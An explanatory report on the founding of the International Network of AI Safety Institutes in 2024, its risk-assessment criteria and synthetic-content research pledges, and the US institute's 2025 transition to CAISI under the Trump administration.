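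Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the plainest call for regulation. "I think we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory," he said in answer to a question, adding that lawmakers would have to be very careful about how they did it. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024), he argued that the leading companies, including Anthropic, had written their own safety policies, but nobody verified that they followed them. Public attention and employees' concern had created some pressure, but he did not think it would be enough.

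According to Miller (2024), in *Mandatory testing of AI systems needed soon, Anthropic CEO says*, Amodei thought mandatory testing would be needed within the next year or so. He expected systems more capable than the smartest people could arrive as early as 2026. He also wanted the rules to be flexible, because the technology was changing quickly and the worst dangers were still hypothetical. His position was not purely selfless, since a company that already submits its models to government testers has less to lose from such a law than one that doesn't. It was still more demanding than anything the ten governments put into their joint documents. Earlier that year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill that would have required some testing of the largest models.

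### The mission statement's four priorities

In the mission statement, the members described the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They aimed to reach a common technical understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them, which they hoped would help countries adopt compatible principles and practices. They named four priorities, and every member intended to contribute to each.

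The members planned to work with other scientists to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and to share the most relevant results "as appropriate". Each government decides what is appropriate. If US AISI found that a model could help with a new kind of cyberattack, it could withhold the finding from the other nine members because the details were classified or its agreement with the developer forbade disclosure, and still comply with the statement.

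Testing was the priority with the most specific activities. Members planned to work towards common best practices, and they mentioned joint tests and the exchange of results from national evaluations, again "as appropriate". Before the meeting, IAPS had argued that exchanging results would avoid duplicated work and inform institutes that had no access to unreleased models. But there were good reasons for the qualification, since a company might be less willing to hand over a model if it knew the results would be shared more widely, and some results would bear on national security.

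The members committed to little on guidance. They planned to develop shared approaches to matters such as interpreting tests, but did not commit to issuing joint guidance to developers or adopting each other's. A shared approach would help institutes agree on what a result means. For instance, two institutes might both find that a model solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking exercises, but one might consider this alarming and the other unremarkable.

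In the mission statement, the network's members planned to include countries in every region and at every level of development by sharing information and technical tools where possible. Hong Yuen Poon, a senior official in Singapore's digital ministry, argued for this at the meeting, saying that countries needed a "helping-one-another mindset", including towards developing countries without the resources to study AI safety fully (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024, *US gathers allies to talk AI safety*). The statement did not set aside money or training places for developing countries.

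In November 2024 the members used the phrase "we plan to" for all four priorities, so a government that later changed its plans would not be breaking a promise. Since Seoul they had narrowed a long list of possible work to four areas and begun some of that work, but they had not made firmer commitments.

The caution was partly justified, because several members had no institute yet and the science was unsettled. Kelly said in December that it is difficult for policymakers to recommend safeguards "when we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't".

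### What the members left out

The mission statement contains no binding duties or budget. It does not create a secretariat, set voting rules, or set a threshold for dangerous capabilities at which members would agree that a model needs stronger safeguards.

CSIS had advised the members to publish a statement of the Network's goals, scope, methods of collaboration and relationship to other international bodies working on AI. It also suggested a comprehensive list of the risks they would test for. The members set out their goals and broad areas of work, but they produced no such list and said little about how they would work together.

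Outside analysts had also proposed a secretariat, a permanent office to organise meetings, manage admissions, raise money and keep joint projects moving. In *Safer together*, an article for the OECD's website on AI policy before the meeting, the non-profit group The Future Society compared three ways of setting one up. If members took turns running it, they would share the influence, but priorities might shift with every handover and the office could lose its institutional memory. A permanent office in one country would be steadier, but the host might dominate it or appear to. The United Nations or the OECD could offer legitimacy and an established way of raising money, but decisions would be slower and the most advanced models might get less attention. The article recommended using the San Francisco meeting to settle the Network's scope and membership criteria. It also warned that institutes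 should not depend too heavily on one another, since a political shift could end the cooperation.

The Network's lack of risk thresholds is easier to defend than its lack of a secretariat. IAPS considered the acceptable level of risk more a question of values than of evidence, and thought the Network should not address it. A group of scientists from ten governments has no obvious authority to decide how much danger the public in each country should accept. But without a common office or budget, the members had to rely on whichever institutes could spare staff to arrange the next meeting.

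### The six criteria for assessing risk

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) says that an assessment of a particular AI system's risks should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model would help people with little training break into a hospital's computers. It recruits 60 volunteers who know some basic programming and gives each a day to get into a copy of a hospital network. Thirty may use only a search engine, and three of them succeed. The other thirty may also use the model, and nine succeed. The success rate is 30 per cent with the model and 10 per cent without it, a difference of 20 percentage points.

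To make that figure actionable, the institute could decide beforehand to tolerate a rise of up to 15 points and to advise the developer to strengthen the model's safeguards before release if the rise is larger. A rise of 20 points would then lead to that advice. The institute should also be able to explain why it chose to study hospitals, for example because an attack would be severe or because hospitals are poorly prepared for one.

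To be transparent, it must publish how it found the volunteers, what it counted as success and how many people succeeded in each group. It could withhold the attack methods that the model suggested, since the members allow exceptions for safety, privacy and commercial secrets.

A comprehensive assessment needs more than one experiment. The institute might add automated hacking tests and study past attacks on hospitals, then estimate how many operations a hospital would cancel after a cyberattack. It would also have to consider what changes when millions of people can use the model. The members also asked for balance, so the institute should examine whether hospital technicians could use the same model to find and repair weaknesses.

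"Multistakeholder" means that people from outside the institute contribute to the assessment and help interpret its results. Here they would include the hospital's technicians and doctors, patients' groups and the developer. A technician might notice that the experiment exaggerates the damage because the copied network lacks a real hospital's backup system.

Because models change, the institute should also repeat the experiment, running it during development and again before release, and then watch for real incidents. If another company connected the model to software that can act without supervision, the original figures would no longer be reliable.

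The institute would record the version of the model, the instructions, the tools and the time limit so that others could repeat the experiment. If a second institute did so, and six of its thirty volunteers succeeded with the model against three of thirty without it, the rise would be 10 points. That is below the limit, so the advice to the developer would be reversed. With groups this small, chance alone could easily explain the difference between the two institutes' results. Repeating the experiment would reveal this problem, but solving it would take many more volunteers.

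Some of the criteria conflict. Nobody can repeat an experiment exactly if part of the method is secret, so the members asked for transparency and reproducibility only as far as possible. Consulting widely takes time, which makes it harder to repeat an assessment for every new version.

The members also kept considerable freedom. Each government may "conduct, apply, and adapt" assessments in line with its own and international frameworks, and the joint statement mentions tolerance levels only as an example. One member could therefore set its limit in the hospital case at 5 points and another at 25, and both would be following the criteria. Members did not have to use the same experiment either, so the criteria did not yet provide the common scale that Kelly and Allen had discussed in July. The criteria are more useful as a checklist, which an outside expert could use to point out, for instance,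 that an institute's published assessment never considered what happens after release.

None of the criteria corresponds to Raimondo's rule that a system should not be released if nobody can certify that it is safe. The members described how to assess a risk and left each government to decide how to respond.

### The United States as inaugural chair

According to the fact sheet, US AISI "will serve as the inaugural Chair", and members would use the two-day meeting to discuss the details of governance, structure and how often to meet. The documents released that day do not explain how the members chose the chair, how long its term would last or what it could decide alone. The word "inaugural" suggests that the members expected another of them to take over later.

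The role came with little formal power. Shortly before the meeting, IAPS had described the Network as a gathering of separate bodies rather than a body in its own right, with no written procedure for admitting members or making decisions. Under those conditions, a chair can propose an agenda and speak for the group but cannot oblige anyone to join a project. Kelly presided in San Francisco, and NIST published the joint statement on its website.

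As chair, the United States could also describe the Network's purpose in its own words. In the fact sheet, the two departments wrote that the United States hoped to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", an argument Kelly had made that summer. In the passage of the mission statement that NIST printed beside it, the ten members instead emphasized cultural and linguistic diversity and sharing the benefits of innovation with countries "at all stages of development". The two aims are compatible, but all ten members had signed on only to the sharing of benefits.

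### The TRAINS taskforce

On the day the meeting opened, the United States also announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a body made up only of US agencies and chaired by US AISI. Its purpose was to test what advanced models can do in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military operations. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the initial members, which included the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and Defense. Ten national laboratories joined on the Energy Department's side, and the National Security Agency on the Defense Department's. The members would jointly develop new evaluations, assess risks and carry out red-teaming exercises, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

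The main reason for setting up the taskforce was domestic. Biden had just directed US AISI, in a National Security Memorandum, to seek tests of frontier models for weapons and cyber risks. The institute was small and could hardly do this alone, and other agencies had the specialists and secure facilities. Officials also had little time before the administration left office in January. *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*, a briefing by the law firm Hunton, describes the taskforce as one of several measures that agencies took quickly as they prepared for the change of administration. Defense One (2024) also mentioned uncertainty about the next president's AI policy in its report on the taskforce.

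NIST's press release mentions the San Francisco meeting but gives no reason for announcing the taskforce alongside it. The meeting guaranteed an audience of reporters, and the taskforce may have reassured people in Washington that cooperation abroad would not replace testing at home. It also showed the other members that their chair could draw on nuclear laboratories and intelligence agencies. These are inferences, but they are consistent with the taskforce's stated aims of maintaining American leadership in AI and preventing adversaries from misusing American innovation.

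The United States divided the work between the Network and the taskforce. The Network's pilot test covered academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, while the taskforce took on weapons and cyber operations. IAPS had recommended a similar division, in which only governments that already exchanged intelligence would share methods for testing national security risks. Under this division, US chairmanship of the Network gave Kenya no access to the most sensitive American testing. Britain was better placed because it had a separate agreement with US AISI. The taskforce has lasted, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

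### The election and the missing law

Donald Trump had won the presidential election on 5 November on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI. O'Brien and Ortutay wrote that he had not explained which parts he objected to or what he would do with US AISI, and that his transition team did not answer their questions that week. In his first term, he had withdrawn from international agreements on climate and nuclear weapons.

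American officials answered that AI safety did not belong to either party. "This room is bigger than politics," Raimondo told the delegates, arguing that it was in nobody's interest for dangerous AI to reach people who wanted to cause destruction. When Kelly was asked in December what would happen to her institute, she called AI safety a "fundamentally bipartisan issue". Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, said in a recorded message that "global collaboration is essential" and that no country could meet the challenges of AI alone. But Young did not speak for the president-elect, and neither Raimondo nor Kelly could say what Trump would do.

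The foreign delegates quoted in the press were careful not to criticise. On the second day a reporter asked Chappaz whether the United States might pull out of the Paris summit. She replied that everyone needed to be at the table and France would invite them all. She also presented safety as a way to give people enough confidence to use AI, an argument that might appeal to any American government.

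Some outside observers expected continuity. Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, saw "no reason to believe that we'll be doing a 180" on the institute's work. Trump had signed executive orders on AI research and on trustworthy AI in government during his first term, and Biden had kept those policies. This history is fairly weak evidence of continuity, because AI was a much smaller political issue when Trump signed the orders, before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

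Haven (2024), in *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy*, was less sure that the United States would stay in the Network and advised members on how to keep it there. She recommended that they concentrate on catastrophic risks, which had long worried Elon Musk, then an adviser to Trump. She also recommended that they present the Network as a place to exchange testing methods rather than to make rules. She suggested that China might take part through a lower tier of membership, since Trump was unlikely to support a group that admitted it fully. By this reasoning, synthetic content was an unfortunate topic to emphasize, because Musk cared far less about deepfakes than about catastrophic risks.

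The doubts extended to Britain. Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that the British government also seemed to be moving away from the idea of requiring developers to submit their models for testing.

An act of Congress would have given US AISI some protection. Repealing Biden's order would not automatically close the institute, but it would remove much of its purpose, and a new commerce secretary could then close it without Congress's approval.

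Two bills would have changed this. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, sponsored by Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, and the House Science Committee had approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu. ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade association and an advocacy group, had asked Congress to authorise the institute in their October letter. They also argued that the United States could lead joint efforts through its own institute or "risk letting other countries write the rules".

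The Software & Information Industry Association, another trade group, repeated the point on the day the meeting opened, warning that the institute's uncertain future could make it hard for the United States to sustain its leadership (SIIA, 2024). Its motives were partly commercial, since it also hoped that a federal law would prevent stricter state laws. But the warning applied directly to the Network, because the members had just accepted as their chair an institute that a new commerce secretary could close within months, and they had published no procedure for replacing it. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

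## The research money announced in San Francisco and what became of the US share

NIST's fact sheet on the launch lists no funding for the Network's work other than the more than $11 million pledged for research on synthetic content. The largest pledge for the first year came from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which the Trump administration closed less than eight months later.

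### Why synthetic content came first

American officials had already spent a year on synthetic content. Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a report on ways to authenticate, label and detect it, and NIST released a draft on 29 April 2024, according to NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*. NIST reported that US AISI and the EU AI Office both expressed interest in promoting tools for marking and tracing content after their talks that July. Academics and civil society leaders also named malicious synthetic content as a concern at a session summarised in the Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024).

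On 17 October, five weeks before the San Francisco meeting, US AISI published a call to action, *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*. In it, US AISI invited public and private funders to pay for research on the subject, which it described as a priority for the institute and a focus of the Network's first meeting. The institute had $10 million for all its work, so it could hardly have paid for much of this research itself.

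The case for this research rested largely on harm that was already happening, whereas the catastrophic risks discussed at the same meeting were potentially far worse but mostly still in the future. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* Amodei's warning that people laugh at a chatbot's odd remarks today, but that developers need to get control of such behaviour before models acquire more dangerous abilities. This research was also better suited to private funding than the TRAINS taskforce's work on weapons, since a foundation can pay a university to attack watermarks and publish the results.

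The subject also suited funders who disliked the emphasis on catastrophe. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic group, had announced $30 million in December 2023 to put immediate AI risks ahead of threats to humanity's survival. Its pledge in San Francisco was less than 1 per cent of that sum.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A digital watermark is information that a developer builds into the content itself, in the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Some watermarks are visible, like the stamp across a stock photograph. Others are hidden, and only a detector program can find them.

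Hidden watermarks in text often rely on statistics. Suppose a company programs its model to favour a secret half of the vocabulary. In a 200-word passage, a human writer who doesn't know the list will use about 100 favoured words. The model might use 140, which would happen by chance less than once in a million passages, so a detector only has to count the favoured words. But translating the passage into French replaces those words and removes the surplus.

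A provenance record is a history of where a piece of content came from and who changed it. It usually travels with the file as metadata, which is information about the file. A news photographer's camera might record the time and place of a picture and add a cryptographic signature. An editor who crops the picture adds another signed entry. If someone later alters the image without signing, a reader's software can detect that the image no longer matches the record. The best-known specification for these records is C2PA, and adoption is growing from a low base.

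The record is easy to lose because a screenshot copies the picture without it. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), the guidance that US AISI released at the meeting, therefore suggests combining signed metadata, which can hold more detail, with a hidden watermark, which is more likely to survive as an image moves between platforms. Neither shows that the content is true. A genuine photograph of an old flood would pass every check even if it were posted as a picture of this week's flood.

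Without a watermark or a record, investigators have to use detectors that look for statistical traces of AI in the content. These detectors give probabilities and make mistakes. Early research found that they are more likely to flag English essays by second-language learners as AI-generated, which is a serious problem if a teacher relies on the result.

### What the research agenda covered

In November 2024 the members outlined an agenda with three technical priorities: how secure and robust current transparency techniques are, what new techniques might work, and how to stop models from producing harmful content. Australia and Canada then led the work on a full version, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content*, published on 14 July 2025.

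The members wanted better benchmarks for how well current watermarking techniques resist removal, tampering and forgery. Forgery matters because someone could put a false watermark on a real photograph to discredit it. However, a watermark that is very hard to remove could let others track the person who made the content.

The work on new techniques included text watermarks that survive translation and detectors that work equally well across languages. For safeguards, the members proposed research on fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular use. Even small, apparently harmless adjustments can weaken a model's refusals. The members also noted that a harmless picture and a harmless instruction may together lead a model to produce something harmful. Well-resourced companies do much of the existing work on safeguards against fake intimate images, so there was a reasonable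 case for funding more work by independent academics.

The full version added a fourth area, the effect on society. The members asked how synthetic content spreads, how it affects public trust, and whether labelling schemes might deepen existing inequalities, particularly outside the richer countries.

Much of this follows the American call of October 2024, which mentioned weak watermarks, security gaps in content authentication and the effects on information systems abroad. Some American suggestions were dropped, including copyright violations and ways to prove that an online user is a real person.

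Nine of the ten members, all except the United States, supported the finished agenda. The United States was still a member of the Network, since Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that American officials attended the members' meeting in Vancouver that month. The members published no reason for the omission. The most likely explanation is that the new administration had by then changed the US institute's priorities. Supporting the agenda would have committed the United States to little, because it is not binding and each member still decides its own priorities.

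### How the pledges add up

The fact sheet lists six pledges, three from governments and three from private funders.

| Funder | Pledge | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID | $3.8 million | Fiscal year 2025 | Capacity building, research and use of safe AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | $1.42 million (A$2.2 million) | Every year, no end date given | Identifying and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
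| South Korea | $1.8 million | Every year for four years | Detecting, preventing and reducing those risks, through its AI safety institute |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Not stated | Scholarship in line with the research agenda |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | Not stated | Safeguards that reduce risks from what models produce |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | 2025 | Support for the research agenda |

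With one year of Korean funding included, the announced money adds up to $11.27 million (3.8 + 1.42 + 1.8 + 3 + 1 + 0.25), which fits the official "more than $11 million". Including all four Korean years would bring the sum to $16.67 million, but the officials who prepared the fact sheet apparently counted only one. Neither figure is a complete total, because Australia's pledge was also annual.

USAID's $3.8 million is about 34 per cent of the smaller sum, $11.27 million, and 23 per cent of the larger one. The US share of the smaller sum rises to roughly 70 per cent if the three private pledges, from the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network and the AI Safety Fund, all count as American. The first two are American organisations, and four American companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded the fund's parent body.

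The government's share came from an aid budget for "safe and responsible AI" in general, so not all of it had to go to research on synthetic content. If USAID had spent a quarter of it on that research, the US government would have contributed $950,000, about half of what South Korea promised for a single year. The Commerce Department, whose institute chaired the Network, pledged nothing from its own budget.

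### The end of USAID

USAID had barely two months to spend the money before Donald Trump took office in January 2025. A stop-work order then paused its programmes. On 10 March, after a six-week review, Marco Rubio, the new secretary of state, announced that the government was cancelling 83 per cent of them, some 5,200 contracts. On 1 July the agency ceased to exist and the State Department absorbed what remained, according to Georgetown SFS's *The future of foreign aid*. The fiscal year named in the pledge had three months left. Also in July, at Trump's request, Congress took back billions of dollars in aid it had already approved, according to Eco-Business' *How international aid groups are dealing with the pain of slashed USAID*.

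There appears to be no public record that USAID spent any of the $3.8 million on synthetic content or specifically decided to cancel the pledge. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025) shows why it is hard to find out. A week after Rubio's announcement, the government's published list contained only about 2,900 cancelled contracts, far fewer than he had claimed. A State Department spokesperson said that critical programmes were still active but did not say whether any involved AI.

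Among the AI projects that Bloomberg Law could identify, the government cancelled one that detected tuberculosis from the sound of coughs and another that gave early warning of famine. It also ended a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation that taught "responsible computing" to future AI specialists in Kenya, South Africa and elsewhere, putting $1.8 million of federal money at risk. That partnership resembles the capacity building described in the pledge, although nobody has publicly linked the two. Given the scale of the cuts, probably little or none of the $3.8 million reached researchers working on synthetic content.

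The loss mattered beyond the sum itself because USAID's pledge was the only one of the six aimed specifically at work in poorer countries, and the members had promised in their mission statement to include countries at every level of development. Aubra Anthony of the Carnegie Endowment told Bloomberg Law that others would fill the gap, and that the closure strengthened the case for countries that wanted to move away from an American-led AI agenda. Anthony used to work for USAID, so she was hardly neutral, but other members were already paying for similar work. In autumn 2025 Canada's development research agency, IDRC, announced an African hub on AI safety at the University of Cape Town, in a programme it funds with the British Foreign Office. The hub was the twelfth laboratory in an existing African network, so it was probably not only a response to the American withdrawal.

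### What became of the other pledges

South Korea's work on the subject is the most clearly documented. Kim Myung-joo, the first director of its institute, said in November 2024 that the government had already set aside money for measures against deepfakes in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. In October 2025 a deputy prime minister visited the institute and watched demonstrations of deepfake detection, The Asia Business Daily reported. This is good evidence that the work is under way, but no public account shows whether the institute has received $1.8 million a year for it. Kim's remark suggests that part of the pledge may have been money already in the budget.

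There is less public information about the Australian pledge. CSIRO's *Landmark research centre positions Australia for a safe and responsible AI future* describes a centre in Adelaide that CSIRO helped to found. The centre studies, among other things, how to link AI-generated content to trusted data sources. CSIRO did not connect the centre with the pledge, and no public record shows A$2.2 million a year going to research on synthetic content.

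The closest match to the Knight Foundation's pledge is a grant of $750,000, a quarter of what it promised. IPIE, an international panel that studies the online information environment, announced the grant in December 2024 for work on digital literacy, policy fellowships and a summit (IPIE, 2024). Neither organisation tied it to the Network's agenda. There appears to be no public record of how Omidyar Network spent its $250,000.

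The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for proposals that opened on 16 December, lists the authentication of synthetic media as one of five topics. Its questions on that topic, about how well watermarks and signed metadata withstand removal, tampering and forgery, closely match the Network's. But the call was mainly about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Reviewers were to judge a project's impact by what it did for the security and evaluation of agents, which put proposals on watermarks at a disadvantage.

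A year later the fund announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the grants came from calls for proposals that included synthetic content, but none of the project titles mentions it. Most of the projects concern biological threats, cyberattacks or the behaviour of agents. The fund could still argue that it kept its promise, because the pledge was broad enough to cover safeguards against other dangerous outputs. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money is reserved for narrow projects on "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security.

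Canada pledged nothing in San Francisco but has since funded a project that clearly fits the agenda. In November 2025, CIFAR, the research organisation that runs a programme for Canada's institute, gave $700,000 to a team that will spend two years building open-source tools to protect courts from synthetic evidence (CIFAR, 2025).

### NIST AI 100-4

The US guidance released alongside the pledges has lasted better than the US research money. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4) surveys technical methods and how to test them, but sets no standard that companies must meet. Besides watermarks, metadata and detectors, it covers ways to keep models from producing sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. Developers can remove such images from the training data, block requests for them and check the model's output. Platforms can also keep digital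 fingerprints of confirmed illegal images to recognise copies.

NIST's staff wrote that no single technique solves the problem, that researchers had not fully examined how well many of the techniques work, and that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. They recommended several layers of protection for sensitive uses such as election security.

When Trump revoked Biden's executive order, he removed the instruction behind NIST's report but did not withdraw the report. NIST still lists it in its publications database (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024), with no notice of withdrawal. It is not known how many companies follow the guidance, because it is voluntary and nobody has to report using it. The report has at least influenced the Network. The glossary in the Canadian edition of the Network's *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*, which nine members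 support, defines digital watermarking in almost exactly NIST's words.

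## The change of administration and the new mandate of the US institute, January to June 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), and he gave no separate reason for including it. US AISI stayed open because the Commerce Department had created it by administrative decision and had not decided to close it, but its staff had lost the instructions they had spent a year carrying out.

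In the same order, Trump directed his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued and to recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. The review covered the October 2024 memorandum, which had made US AISI the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary safety testing.

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), issued on 23 January, set a replacement policy of preserving and extending the country's "global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. The word "safe" appears in it only in the title of Biden's order. Three senior advisers were to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify actions that might obstruct the new policy. The agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. The new order did not mention US AISI,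 but the review plainly covered it, since the Commerce Department had set up the institute to carry out the department's share of Biden's order. An action plan for AI was due within 180 days, in late July, and until then the institute's staff could only guess how much of their work the White House wanted to keep.

### Kelly's departure and the cancelled trip to Paris

Kelly left the institute on 5 February, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). In a LinkedIn post, she wrote that the institute's mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation". The US institute still chaired the Network, and the directors of the member institutes were due to meet in Paris on 11 February, during the AI Action Summit.

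Reuters' *Trump’s Paris AI summit delegation won’t include AI Safety Institute staff*, citing three unnamed sources, reported that the administration had cancelled plans to send officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security to the summit, including representatives of US AISI. The delegation, led by Vice President JD Vance, would include Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

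Reuters' sources cautioned that the absence probably reflected a department still in transition. That is plausible because the Senate did not confirm Howard Lutnick as commerce secretary until the week after the summit, and the cancellations also affected a department with no part in running the institute. But the White House sent its own AI advisers, so it could have chosen to send a few scientists too. Axios later wrote that the institute's employees had not been invited. Reuters' account is more specific, but in both versions the Network's chair had none of its own technical staff in Paris.

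Vance told the summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and was "not here to talk about AI safety", according to CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025). Axios reported that he also said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which 61 countries and regional blocs supported, including China. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Britain wanted more on national security and more practical detail on global governance, while the United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Network's mission statement, which the United States had joined three months earlier, also made inclusion a priority.

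### American officials at the Network's own meeting

American officials did take part in the Network's meeting in Paris. The best account is in AISI Japan's *AISIの今年度の取り組み状況と今後の取り組み予定* (2025), slides prepared for a Japanese government meeting in March. The United States, as chair, hosted the directors for two hours at the George Marshall Center on the afternoon of 11 February. US AISI joined online, and officials from the State Department and the Executive Office of the President also took part. The slides do not name these officials, so it is unclear whether Parker or Krishnan attended.

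The Americans proposed collaboration with business as a new topic. Some participants thought the members should first clarify the purpose of their meetings, and the directors agreed to concentrate on technical matters. They hardly discussed admitting new members. AISI Japan also recorded an intention to continue the Network's meetings, apparently as the American position. This was probably the most important point for the other nine members, who had no other official word on whether their chair meant to stay.

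The directors expected to meet next in July in Vancouver, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading academic conference. In San Francisco, before the change of administration, US officials had argued for holding the Network's meetings as side events at scientific conferences and had suggested this one. The directors kept to that plan even after those officials began to leave.

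The Japanese slides also give the length of the American chairmanship as one year, a detail that the documents released in San Francisco had left out. Members were to choose a vice-chair after six months. In Paris they postponed the choice of the next chair until July. Undated slides from Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, name the United States as chair but describe the leadership as undecided between the Paris summit and July, probably because nobody knew who would lead next. Kim Myung-joo, the head of the Korean institute, said in July that Britain would take over from the United States after November (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). So the United States still held the chair in Paris and kept it through the spring.

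The Network could keep working while the United States, its chair, was distracted, because other members ran the daily work. AISI Japan reported that Australia and Canada chaired the track on synthetic content, Singapore and Japan the one on testing, and Britain and the EU the one on risk assessment. The United States chaired none of them. The morning after the directors' meeting, Singapore and Japan ran a technical workshop at a French national laboratory. The members also published a joint test in Paris, to which the United States had contributed only input and analysis (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

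In an interview for *AI safety institute network not endangered, despite uncertainty, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025), Kim said that the members had held all their planned events in Paris. He said the uncertainty might last a few more months, but that the Network was in less danger than it appeared. Kim's institute was only a few months old, so he had good reason to hope this was true, but the Japanese record of the meetings supports him.

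### The planned dismissals

The institute's staff faced a more direct threat a week after the summit. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at NIST, about 15 per cent of its roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the plan targeted staff still on probation, which usually lasts a year in US agencies. It was part of wider cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk.

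Most of US AISI's employees were on probation because the institute was new. A cut to all probationary staff would therefore have hit it far harder than an older part of NIST, even if the White House had not singled it out. Axios wrote at the time that it was unclear whether the administration disliked the institute's work or simply found its staff the easiest to fire. The plan also threatened the jobs of more than half of the staff who managed federal subsidies for semiconductor factories, whose work had little to do with AI safety.

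Neither body had a permanent head to argue for its staff. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year. Outsiders defended the staff instead. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the savings would be trivial and the harm to national security immense. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". Both men were already campaigning for a larger institute, but their arguments suited an administration that cared more about competition than safety.

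Meyer's article wrongly declared the institute "effectively done for". By early summer, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* had reported that the institute narrowly avoided major DOGE cuts. It may still have lost some staff, and there appears to be no public count of how many people the government dismissed or how many left on their own. Even five or six departures would have mattered to a team as small as US AISI's.

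Lutnick may have been one reason the institute survived, although nothing public shows that he intervened. At his confirmation hearing in January he praised NIST's scientists for their understanding of AI and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach modelled on the agency's work in cybersecurity. He wanted the United States to write standards that other countries would follow, so that the world "goes with our standards", and the administration needed people who could do that work.

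### From "Safety and Leadership" to "Standards and Innovation"

The word "safety" had been losing favour. According to CSIS, it was widely rumoured during the Paris summit that the US institute would drop the word, and days later the British institute replaced it with "security". Some members of Congress had wanted a different name even earlier. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had sponsored one of the two failed bills to authorise the institute, said in February that he would reintroduce legislation to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. A Democrat had co-sponsored his bill the year before, so wanting a new name did not necessarily mean opposing the institute's work.

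The administration at first planned to keep "safety" in the institute's name and call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to two people familiar with the matter cited by Axios. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the institute kept largely the same responsibilities, including international engagement.

On 3 June Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out the change, and its full title describes the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Nobody has publicly explained why the name changed between the draft and the announcement. Only one person's description of the draft is available, so we cannot tell whether the duties changed too. Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress, because no statute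 had ever defined the institute's name or tasks.

He said of the change that people had for too long used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This makes little sense as a description of US AISI, which had issued only voluntary guidance and tested models only with the developers' consent. He also did not announce the repeal of any particular standard. His list of CAISI's duties is much closer to the old institute's work than his remarks suggest.

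### What Lutnick kept and what he added

| CAISI's duties from June 2025 | What US AISI had done or been asked to do |
|---|---|
| Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research | Main government contact for voluntary safety testing, under the October 2024 memorandum |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024 |
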